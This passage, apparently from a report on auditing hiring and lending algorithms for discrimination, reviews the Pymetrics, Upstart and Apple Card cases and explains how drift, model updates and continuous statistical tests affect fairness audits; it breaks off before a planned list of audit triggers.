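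The auditors examined this process in the summer of 2020. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not receive players' sex or race. They also acted as a dishonest client, supplying distorted training data to try to get a biased model past the test. The distorted data could prevent the code from finding a fair model, but not from running the test.

Pymetrics' software did not prevent employees from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, safeguards the auditors considered reasonable.

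The auditors also investigated missing data. Some groups skipped more of the games' measurements than others, and Pymetrics filled each gap with the typical value for all players. This could have distorted the results for the groups with more gaps. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model they examined still satisfied the four-fifths rule at all but the strictest cutoffs.

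The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had listed. Before starting, they had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, test combinations of race and sex, or examine how Pymetrics retested its models on real applicants after deployment. Pymetrics had expressed interest in testing combinations, but both sides feared legal trouble if a client chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not require.

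Pymetrics paid for the audit, but the contract addressed some of the usual concerns about paid auditors. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors had to give Pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, but they had the final say over what they published. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The audit's agreed scope explains its omissions better than its funding does.

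### Why a model can pass on a test group and fail on applicants

Having equal numbers from each group makes the pass rates more precise, but it does not make the players resemble the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model passes 70% of players with fast reactions and 30% of those with slow ones:

| | White players with fast reactions | Black players with fast reactions | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Ratio |
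|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | 50% | 45% | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Applicants for one job | 75% | 40% | 60% | 46% | 0.77 |

Both rows show the same model. It passes on the test group but fails on the applicants, perhaps because this employer recruits its White applicants mainly from universities and its Black applicants mainly from an older workforce.

The auditors wrote that they could not directly audit the make-up of the bias group, and that the bias test might be flawed if the group did not represent likely applicants. Pymetrics gave them some reassurance by showing that its players came from 191 countries and that it had built models for a wide range of occupations. But variety across the whole database does not establish that a test group resembles the applicants for one job.

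Wilson and colleagues were also reassured by Pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. They called this a reasonable safeguard, but they had agreed not to audit it.

Pymetrics described the result more broadly in public. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, co-founder Frida Polli said the Northeastern team had audited the tests to ensure that they "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The audit had checked whether the company's process met its own fairness test before deployment, but had not measured what happened to job applicants.

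### What 4.2 million applications showed

Researchers at Pymetrics later analysed data on real applicants and found no difference large enough to warrant scrutiny under the US standard. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this analysis reported only aggregate results. They obtained Pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 1,746 positions, and compared the groups in two ways.

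The pooled results for all positions were consistent with the company's. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the White rate was 0.90, for Black applicants (52.5 ÷ 58.3).

Of the 772 positions that could be tested separately, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants after correction for multiple tests, down from 17.6% before correction. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all their applications. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

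Both results can be true because differences in other positions partly offset the shortfall in those 82. The published figures imply that Black applicants submitted about 155,000 applications in total, so the pooled gap of 5.8 percentage points amounts to a shortfall of about 9,000 recommendations. In the 82 positions alone, the shortfall measured against the most selected group was 11,513 recommendations, or about 29 for every 100 applications.

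The shortfall in about a tenth of the positions was therefore larger than in the pooled data. Better results in other positions, or more applications to jobs whose models recommended most people, could have offset part of it when the data were pooled, as in the earlier examples.

Averaging the ratios from separate positions also hides the problem. The average for Black applicants was 0.84, lower than the pooled ratio but still above 0.8. Grouping similar jobs did not help much either. Among business and financial jobs, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 13.9% of the positions had adverse impact against them after correction, compared with only 3.1% of sales positions.

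The 2020 audit also excluded groups defined by both sex and race. When the researchers compared these groups, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, which comes from a comparison by race alone.

A smaller share of positions had adverse impact against Asian applicants, but they submitted more applications and lost more recommendations in total (29,320). By contrast, the results by sex largely support Pymetrics' claims. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact against women, and only one had it against men.

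### How far the Pymetrics finding goes

About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, partly because each employer decided whether Pymetrics could ask about race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the total adverse impact, since they could not count affected people who left the question blank or test positions with too little data. The 10.6% rate applies only to the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, and the other positions may have had a higher or lower rate.

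The study also measured recommendations, not job offers. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation, as Pymetrics advised, but some clients divided the scores differently. Bommasani and colleagues could not see what recruiters did, but they believe employers were very likely to reject anyone without a recommendation, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

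The researchers could not tell whether the scores predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Their evidence therefore concerns only the first step of a disparate impact case, and they state that adverse impact does not necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal. Some of the positions may not have been subject to US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London.

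The study does not show that the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. Some of the applications came before their audit, and the auditors made no claim about models that Pymetrics customised for particular clients. The records also covered 555 models, about one for every three positions, so a model could pass its test once and then screen several different sets of applicants.

It is less clear what happened to the retesting that Pymetrics described. The company may have replaced the models for some of the 82 positions after finding a problem, in which case the records would include applications from before the replacement, or it may have used a different test. An audit of the retesting records could have distinguished between these explanations.

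Before the study appeared, Pymetrics (2023) stated in a white paper that it removes bias from each algorithm and makes "frequent checks" after deployment, because the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. Its agreement with the researchers gave it 30 days to review the study and the right to have any corrective steps documented there, but the study describes none. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

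### Upstart's results under a no-action letter

Upstart provides banks with a model that estimates the risk of a loan and sets its interest rate. The model uses information about applicants' education and work as well as ordinary credit data. In 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, a statement that the agency does not intend to act against a company over a specified practice, to Upstart. In return, the CFPB required Upstart to share information about its applications, its lending decisions and how it affected people who had struggled to get credit.

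Two CFPB officials published some of the results in August 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019). They reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were about twice as likely to be approved. The fair lending tests showed no disparities that required further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan.

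These results came from Upstart's own simulations, which the CFPB did not repeat. Upstart also built the hypothetical traditional model for the comparison and checked it for discrimination.

A model can approve more people in every group without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose the traditional model approves 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a new model approves 27% more applicants from each group, the rates rise to 50.8% and 38.1%, and the ratio is still 0.75. Upstart published increases of 23% to 29% across the groups tested, so the ratio between any two groups' approval rates could have changed by only about 5% in either direction. More people might have obtained loans, which is a benefit, but the comparison could not establish that Upstart approved different groups at similar rates.

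In November 2020 the CFPB replaced the first letter with a second. Upstart (2020) had applied for it, noting that it had sent the agency information every quarter since 2017 and offering to do more fair lending tests. In the new letter, the CFPB (2020) promised that for 36 months it would not take supervisory or enforcement action over alleged discrimination by the model. It required Upstart to test for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory alternatives. It also stated that the letter was not an endorsement and expressed no legal conclusion, so a bank could not properly treat it as proof of fairness.

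### The comparison of loan prices by college

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, a report that tested Upstart's use of education data. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the group concluded that applicants who had attended certain minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants because of their choice of college. Upstart disputed the findings. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that later became Upstart's independent monitor, took no position on who was right.

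Several Democratic senators wrote to Upstart about the report, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund joined the discussions. Upstart then changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' average income instead of their students' average admission test scores.

Graduates' incomes could have caused a similar problem, so Upstart also adjusted those figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If a college in the first set averages $44,000, it is 10% above the average for its set, so Upstart would treat it like a college in the second set that averages $55,000.

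The monitor tested the model only after these changes and did not measure their effect, so its results cannot confirm or refute the price comparison.

### What the monitor found

In December 2020, Upstart, the Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. The monitor worked with two analytics firms to study applicants from the first quarter of 2021. It estimated their race with BISG and gave every application the same loan amount and term so that differences in what people requested would not affect the result. It left out applicants whom every partner bank's own rules would have excluded, because Upstart's model had not caused those rejections.

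The monitor followed up on any approval ratio below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. It argued that the stricter standard suits lending because a developer can change an automated credit model and predict the effects fairly precisely, which is harder with many hiring tests. The ratio was below 0.90 for Black applicants and above it for women. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups.

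Upstart's own analyses for the same quarter also showed a disparity for Black applicants by the monitor's standard. Yet Upstart said that none of the internal tests it had reported to the CFPB had identified unlawful discrimination. Both statements can be true because adverse impact is not the same as unlawful discrimination. Whether a model passes also depends on the standard, since a ratio of 0.85 would pass at 0.80 but fail at 0.90. The public reports do not give the ratio, so readers cannot tell whether Upstart's model would have satisfied the four-fifths rule.

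Upstart said it was working to improve its models, according to *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* in National Mortgage News. The company called racial disparities in approvals "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" and said its model was one of the fairest on the market.

The monitor measured a different version of Upstart's model from the one that produced the 2019 results, so its measurement does not prove that the 2019 version had the same gap. But Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found the disparity again in data from the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022.

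The no-action letter was in force during all three quarters. The CFPB ended it in June 2022 (RegReport, *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws*, 2022). The model was in wide use by then, as Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. According to the CFPB, Upstart had asked for the termination so that it could change its models. Upstart said it would continue to test every application for fairness and every model update before using it.

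### The dispute over a less discriminatory alternative

The monitor trained many alternative versions of the main part of Upstart's model and examined two of them closely. It called them Model 2 and Model 4:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
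| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have gained fees from the additional loans, while its partner banks and investors would have earned less. The profit estimates may overstate the loss because they assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew to be false.

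The monitor considered Model 2 accurate enough but not Model 4. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor did not ask it to adopt Model 2. The monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method to choose future models, but Upstart refused.

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to decide whether a small loss of accuracy matters. Suppose the existing model's error on five test samples is 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and an alternative's error is 3 points higher on every sample. Upstart's method compares the two models on each sample. The difference is always 3 points, so the alternative is reliably less accurate. The monitor's method measures how far the existing model's average error of 100 could move by chance, which is about 3.5 points (its standard error). The alternative's average of 103 is within that range, so the monitor would treat it as comparable.

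Upstart argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It said it depends more on accuracy than an ordinary bank does, because outside lenders and investors supply its money and may leave if loans perform worse than predicted. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically reliable and still be too small to matter in practice. It also warned that if an alternative must match the original exactly, a company will rarely adopt one, and its testing programme may become "window-dressing".

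To check whether small differences last, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the following quarter. This only weakly supports the monitor's argument. The test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used data that included the later loans to decide which inputs to remove from the alternative. It also covered only people to whom Upstart's partners had lent.

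Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model predicts more accurately than another, but it does not establish whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's tolerance depends on how much testing the company does, which should not determine how much accuracy a lender gives up for fairness. The monitor calculated a tolerance of 10 points from its own tests and about 5 points from the larger number of test samples that Upstart normally uses. A tolerance based on expected lost profit would be easier to defend, provided the estimate was reliable.

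By March 2024 neither side had persuaded the other, and the monitorship ended. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might accept Upstart's stricter standard. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever an approval ratio is below 0.90. It had also developed its own method of reducing disparities during training but, citing the cost, planned to use it only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well it worked.

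Upstart also proposed a programme that would offer lower interest rates to disadvantaged groups, identified by neighbourhood. Credit law allows such programmes under certain conditions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it and did not comment on its merits.

In the Student Borrower Protection Center's announcement, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, said the company's measures "achieve the same fairness objectives as those recommended by the Monitor." He also said the monitor had confirmed that the model did not lead to pricing disparities or include variables that "implicate" race, sex or age.

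The monitor's conclusions were narrower. It found higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were too small to require follow-up under its rules. It found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex, but it could not rule out that combinations of inputs did.

### Apple Card and the accusations that an inquiry did not support

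Public accusations do not always lead to a finding of discrimination. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The department reviewed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit profiles generally received similar outcomes. The department criticised the issuing bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left some applicants unable to understand their results.

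Spouses who share their money may still have different credit files, so the couples' complaints resembled paired tests but were not necessarily equivalent to them. If a husband holds a couple's mortgage and credit cards in his own name, his wife may have little credit history despite the same household income.

The department's comparison of similar applicants can also miss a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 80% of people with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have long histories, the lender approves 68% of men and 60% of women, a ratio of 0.88. Comparing only men and women with similar histories would show no gap. The Upstart monitor warned that adjusting for credit criteria can hide a disparity that a different model might reduce. This does not show that Apple Card had such a disparity. No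 later evidence seems to contradict the department's conclusion, so Apple Card does not count as a system that passed a check and was later found to disadvantage a group.

### What the missed disparities have in common

Nobody has shown that the Northeastern auditors, Pymetrics or Upstart falsified a result. Each check may well have correctly measured what it was designed to measure. The problems arose because the test group differed from the real applicants, the comparison did not measure the gap between groups, or someone combined results that needed separate tests. More careful calculation would not have fixed these problems.

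The later discoveries depended on unusual access. Pymetrics gave researchers records of millions of applications, and Upstart let a monitor examine a working credit model and publish some of its findings. A company that refuses such access is much less likely to become a documented case, whether or not its system is fairer. These two cases therefore cannot show how often a clean audit is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest legislators consider whether to require access for researchers.

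The table lists each check separately because Pymetrics and Upstart each had more than one favourable result. All the later evidence in the table consists of measurements.

| Check | What it covered | What it missed | Earlier choice that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern's audit of Pymetrics, 2020 | The code and the tests Pymetrics ran before deployment | Adverse impact among real applicants for some jobs, including against Black women and Black men | The agreed question left out real applicants and combinations of race and sex |
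| Pymetrics' own later analysis | Aggregate results for real applicants | Adverse impact in individual positions, which Bommasani and colleagues later found against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 they could test | Combining results from different jobs |
| Upstart's results, published by CFPB officials in 2019 | Whether the model did better than a hypothetical traditional model | Any approval gap that both models shared; the monitor found one for Black applicants in a later version | Comparing two models instead of comparing groups' approval rates |
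| Upstart's internal tests, early 2021 | Whether the results indicated unlawful discrimination | Nothing in the figures themselves, but they showed a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants | The standard for deciding which disparities need follow-up |
| New York's Apple Card inquiry, 2021 | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants, after public complaints | No missed disparity on record | None; the complaints had compared spouses whose credit files could differ |

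## Auditing a system that changes after deployment

Upstart updated its lending model before the independent monitor had finished analysing it, so some of the monitor's results described a model no longer in use. This can happen in any audit, because the results apply to one version of a system, with particular settings, used on the people who applied during a particular period. All of these can change without the auditor's knowledge.

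Some changes are deliberate, such as a software update. Drift, a change over time in the applicants or in how their features relate to outcomes, can make an audit obsolete even if nobody changes the software.

### What can change

| Change | Example | Findings that lapse | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | A warehouse starts recruiting in a second city | Selection rates and impact ratios | Monthly counts of applicants by group and by main features |
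| New relation between features and outcomes | After mass layoffs, a work gap no longer predicts poor performance | Validation, error rates and calibration | Later repayment or job performance, compared with the predictions |
| Retraining | A lender refits its model to last year's loans | Every result for the old model, including the search for a fairer one | Version number, training date and period of the training data |
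| Vendor update or replaced language model | A résumé screen switches to a newer language model | Every result, including paired tests | The vendor's release notes and the exact name of the language model |
| New cutoff or prompt | An employer interviews the top 5% instead of the top 20% | Selection rates; after a new prompt, paired tests too | A dated log of settings |
| Applicants or staff adapt | Applicants copy keywords from the advertisement; recruiters stop opening low-ranked files | Validation and results for the whole hiring process | Changes in the spread of scores and in how often recruiters overrule the tool |

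Paired test results are most likely to remain valid when only the applicants change, because the same software should still give the same answers to the same two résumés. The overall gap between groups may still grow if more of the new applicants are close to the cutoff.

A new cutoff doesn't change the scores, so an auditor who has them can recalculate the impact ratio in minutes. Wilson and colleagues report that Pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles but could set different thresholds for each client. If a client recommended only the top 10% of applicants, the test had not covered that cutoff.

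A change in the applicants and a change in the system can have the same effect on the results. Suppose the share of women who advance falls from 45% to 38% in the month of a vendor update. The employer can score the new applicants with the old version, if it kept a copy. If the old version also advances 38% of the women, the applicants have changed. If it advances 45%, the update caused the fall.

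Lenders can measure how much their applicants have changed with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = the sum, over all categories, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants used to have short credit histories, 50% medium and 30% long, and the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The three terms of the population stability index are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04, so the index is about 0.30. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, treats a value above 0.25 as a sign of meaningful drift. The index cannot show whether the change affects one group more than another. It also cannot detect a change in how credit history relates to repayment, because that relationship can change while the shares stay the same.

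### How far audit results have shifted

The clearest evidence comes from language models, because researchers can give several versions the same task. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) had 12 model versions rate how well résumés matched jobs in 40 occupations, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers changed the applicant's name and college to make 80 variations of each of 400 job and résumé pairs, which gave 384,000 ratings.

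The first version of Llama, Meta's language model, showed gender bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80%. By Llama 3, both had almost disappeared. But between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the share of occupations with bias related to the applicant's college rose from 20% to 40%, an increase that an auditor who varied only names would have missed.

The rise may matter less than it sounds, because Iso and colleagues counted an occupation as biased if their statistical model kept the college as a predictor, however small its effect. For historically Black colleges and women's colleges, the average effects in Llama 3.1 were at most about 0.03 points on the ten-point scale.

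A bias can also reverse direction from one model to the next. In name tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer that switched between these models could not have used an audit of the old one to determine which group, if any, the new one put at a disadvantage.

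Results can shift just as much when the model's output stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor values each home and normally keeps that value for three years. In the southern suburbs in 2017, cheaper homes had much higher assessed values relative to their sale prices. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to price was about 27% lower. That difference shrank to about 23% while the 2017 values were still in force.

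The gap narrowed because prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If their prices rise by 20% and 5% and the assessor changes nothing, the ratios of assessed value to price fall from 1.30 and 1.00 to about 1.08 and 0.95, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.13.

Drift also affected the results when the county introduced a machine-learning model. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the disparity between cheap and expensive homes, but in the southern suburbs in 2023 it had no detectable effect. Part of the disparity there had already disappeared, and price growth had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, so the new values in those neighbourhoods were too high. An auditor who examined only one of these areas could have credited or blamed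 the model for the effects of the housing market.

Liu expects the same problem outside property tax, including in lending, wherever a model's outputs stay fixed while the market moves. US mortgage lenders had to use credit-scoring models from the early 2000s until regulators approved replacements in 2022. That was long enough for drift to occur, but Liu did not measure whether those scores became less fair.

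### When past decisions shape later data

A system's own decisions can also cause drift. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lender that approves two groups at equal rates when it launches its model, although one group has lower average credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 20 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If 10% of group A's borrowers default, their average score rises by 8 points (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). If 20% of group B's borrowers default, their average falls by 4 points. With the same cutoff, the groups' approval rates will gradually move apart.

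Feedback can also prevent retraining from correcting a model's mistakes. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an estimated default risk above 10%. Its model estimates a risk of 15% for applicants with short credit histories, but their true risk is 8%. The lender rejects them all, so it never sees that most would have repaid, and retraining on its own loans repeats the error. If the model had instead estimated 8% when the true risk was 15%, the lender would have approved them, seen the defaults and corrected the estimate. Retraining therefore corrects unjustified approvals more easily than unjustified rejections. If short credit histories are more common in one group, the uncorrected errors fall mainly on that group.

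An employer that retrains its hiring tool on recent recruits learns only about the kinds of people the tool already favours. A stable impact ratio doesn't rule this out. The employer should record which training examples came from applicants the tool selected.

Feedback can occur even when a model works well. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in. For example, a fair lending model might help people build a credit history, which would make its training data out of date.

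### Why yearly audits miss changes

If a vendor updates a tool the week after its yearly audit, the employer may use the new version for almost a year before anyone tests it. Even then, the employer may have had too few applicants for the audit to detect a problem.

Suppose the tool used to advance 50% of both men and women but now advances only 40% of women. An auditor needs about 390 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If 20 women apply each month, it takes over 19 months to reach that number.

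Testing every month produces false alarms, just as testing many jobs does. If there is no real gap, 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With only 20 men and 20 women in each monthly batch, each test has about a 10% chance of detecting the real gap. Over a year, the employer would get at least one alarm about 70% of the time if the gap existed and 46% of the time if it didn't, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a gap.

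The Bonferroni correction controls the false alarms but reduces each month's chance of detecting the gap to about 1%. Repeating the test each month on all applicants to date makes better use of the data, but still produces too many false alarms unless the test accounts for the repeated checking.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that an auditor can check after every applicant. The auditor imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system favours one group. If the system is fair, the gambler cannot make money on average, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness.

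The method works like this:

1. Before seeing the next results, the auditor chooses a bet, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive bet means that the auditor expects men to do better, and a negative one means women.
2. The auditor takes the system's next decision for one man and one woman, and records 1 for an applicant who advances and 0 for one who doesn't.
3. The auditor multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result).
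4. If the total reaches $20, the auditor stops and reports a disparity. Otherwise, the auditor chooses a new bet based on the results so far and continues.

This is how six pairs might go with a bet of 0.2:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiply by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advances | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Advances | Advances | 1.0 | $1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Advances | 0.8 | $0.96 |
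| 4 | Advances | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Rejected | Rejected | 1.0 | $1.15 |
| 6 | Advances | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The limit of $20 comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The false alarm rate over the whole test is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks the total.

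If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the best fixed bet is 0.2, and the total typically reaches $20 after about 300 pairs, or 15 months at 20 pairs a month. If the tool advances only 25% of women, the best bet is 0.5, and the total typically reaches $20 after about 46 pairs, or just over two months. A real auditor would need somewhat longer because they would have to estimate a good bet from the data. Continuous testing can therefore catch a large change early, but a small employer has too few applicants for it to detect a modest one quickly.

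Few audits require a gap of exactly zero. Chugg and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates a stated gap by subtracting it from the result before each bet. It runs two games, one for each direction of the gap, and raises the limit to $40 to allow for both. The wait depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerated one. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 1,450 pairs, or six years at 20 a month.

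The method needs no modification when the model or the applicants change. If a gap opens after 400 pairs and persists, the alarm comes roughly as long after that point as it would have come after the start of the audit had the gap been there all along. This isn't guaranteed for a gap that opens and closes again. An alarm doesn't show when the change began, so the auditor has to look for the cause in the version log.

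Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit default, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes found disparities sooner, but with a very high rate of false alarms. A corrected version was usually slower than betting. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps on the census data, betting still kept false alarms within the set limit, while the corrected test sometimes exceeded it.

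An employer with 30 jobs could run a separate game for each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses how to combine such games. One simple approach is to average the gamblers' totals and raise an alarm when the average reaches $20. A serious disparity in one job can trigger the alarm, but only after that job's gambler has made about $600.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an older method that adds up how far a measurement exceeds a limit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies it to the gap in selection rates, with a limit of 0.10 and an allowance of 0.01 for noise, and raises an alert when the total excess passes 0.10. If the gap is 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 in successive months, the excesses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the alert comes in the fifth month, when they total 0.15. The paper demonstrates this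 only on simulated changes. CUSUM can react quickly to a gradual rise, but if it runs long enough, chance alone will eventually trigger an alert.

All these methods need timely data. An auditor can measure selection rates immediately, but a lender that defines default as missing payments within a year must wait a year to measure error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that data protection law may also prevent companies from collecting applicants' sensitive characteristics, and that there are theoretical limits to what anyone can infer without the missing data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer tests that respond only to changes that worsen a model's performance, but notes that nobody has yet used such methods to judge whether the evidence used in governance is sufficient.

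### Updates that preserve an audit result

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) examine when vendors can update their tools without repeating the whole audit. They assume that the auditor has a sample of applicants and the current system's decisions about them, but doesn't know what kind of model made those decisions. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for ones with the same gap in selection rates as the current system.

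Suppose the current tool advances 50% of men and 45% of women, and the vendor is considering 200 replacements. In what Ajarra and Basu call a weak audit, the auditor only has to find one replacement with a gap close to 5 points. In a strong audit, the auditor has to identify every such replacement, and the vendor could then switch to any of them.

Ajarra and Basu prove that the sample needed for a weak audit depends on how many different patterns of group treatment the possible models can produce. They measure this variety with the statistical parity (SP) dimension, where statistical parity means equal selection rates. A weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite. It is never larger than the usual measure of how hard a type of model is to learn. In this sense, auditing the gap in selection rates requires no more information than reconstructing the model, and sometimes less.

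For a fixed list of N possible models, the sample size that they prove sufficient grows in line with:

(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8N ÷ δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the gap and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. With 200 models, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of a wrong answer, the formula gives about 75,000 applicants. This covers the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice. In experiments with 1,000 records, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student performance data.

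These results assume that the applicants stay the same, so they don't cover drift. They also apply only to the property the auditor measured. A replacement could keep the gap between men and women at 5 points while advancing fewer Black women and more White women. A replacement that preserves an unacceptable gap is also unacceptable.

An earlier approach, which Ajarra and Basu attribute to Yan and Zhang (2022), requires the updated model to give the same answers as before to a chosen set of test applications. Ajarra and Basu object that if the set is large enough to guarantee the result, the owner can hardly change the model. The approach is still useful for checking that nobody has changed the model.

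### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can identify a model with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The auditor publishes the hash of the audited version, and the deployer records the hash of the current version with every decision. The hash should cover the prompt, the cutoff and the code that prepares the data as well as the model, because changing any of them can alter the results.

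A matching hash shows that the company has the audited file, but not that it used the file to make decisions. The auditor can check this by resubmitting a random, secret sample of applications to the live system and comparing the results with the audited file's. If the live system gave a different result on 1% of applications, the chance that 300 results would all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect match on 300 applications is therefore good evidence that the two systems differ on fewer than 1%. The sample has to look like ordinary applications, or a dishonest company could route the sample to the audited version and all other applications to a different one.

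Language models complicate both checks. Many employers use them through an outside company's servers and don't have the model file, so they can't calculate its hash. A model's answers to identical requests can also vary, so the auditor has to submit each application several times and compare how often it advances. An employer should at least choose a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, because a general product name may refer to a different model next month.

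Cryptography offers stronger proof: with a zero-knowledge proof, a vendor can show that a particular model produced a particular decision without revealing the model. The computation required grows with the size of the model, so the method is easier to apply to a small credit model than to a large language model. Some chips can also certify which program they ran, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer. For most employers and lenders, a version log and occasional secret tests seem a more realistic start.

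### What should trigger a new audit

When the software changes, the deployer can replay stored applications through the old and new versions before switching, rather than wait for new applicants. Suppose an employer has last year's applications from 240 women, of whom the old version advanced 120. The new version rejects 19 of those 120 and advances 7 whom the old one rejected, so the selection rate falls from 50% to 45%. McNemar's test gives (|19 − 7| − 1)² ÷ 26 = 4.7, so the fall is statistically significant. The employer has found this fall in a day, whereas monitoring new applicants might have taken years. It should also replay the men's applications, because the new version may be stricter with everyone.

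Replay can't detect changes in the applicants or in how recruiters use the scores. A sensible plan therefore matches the check to the event:

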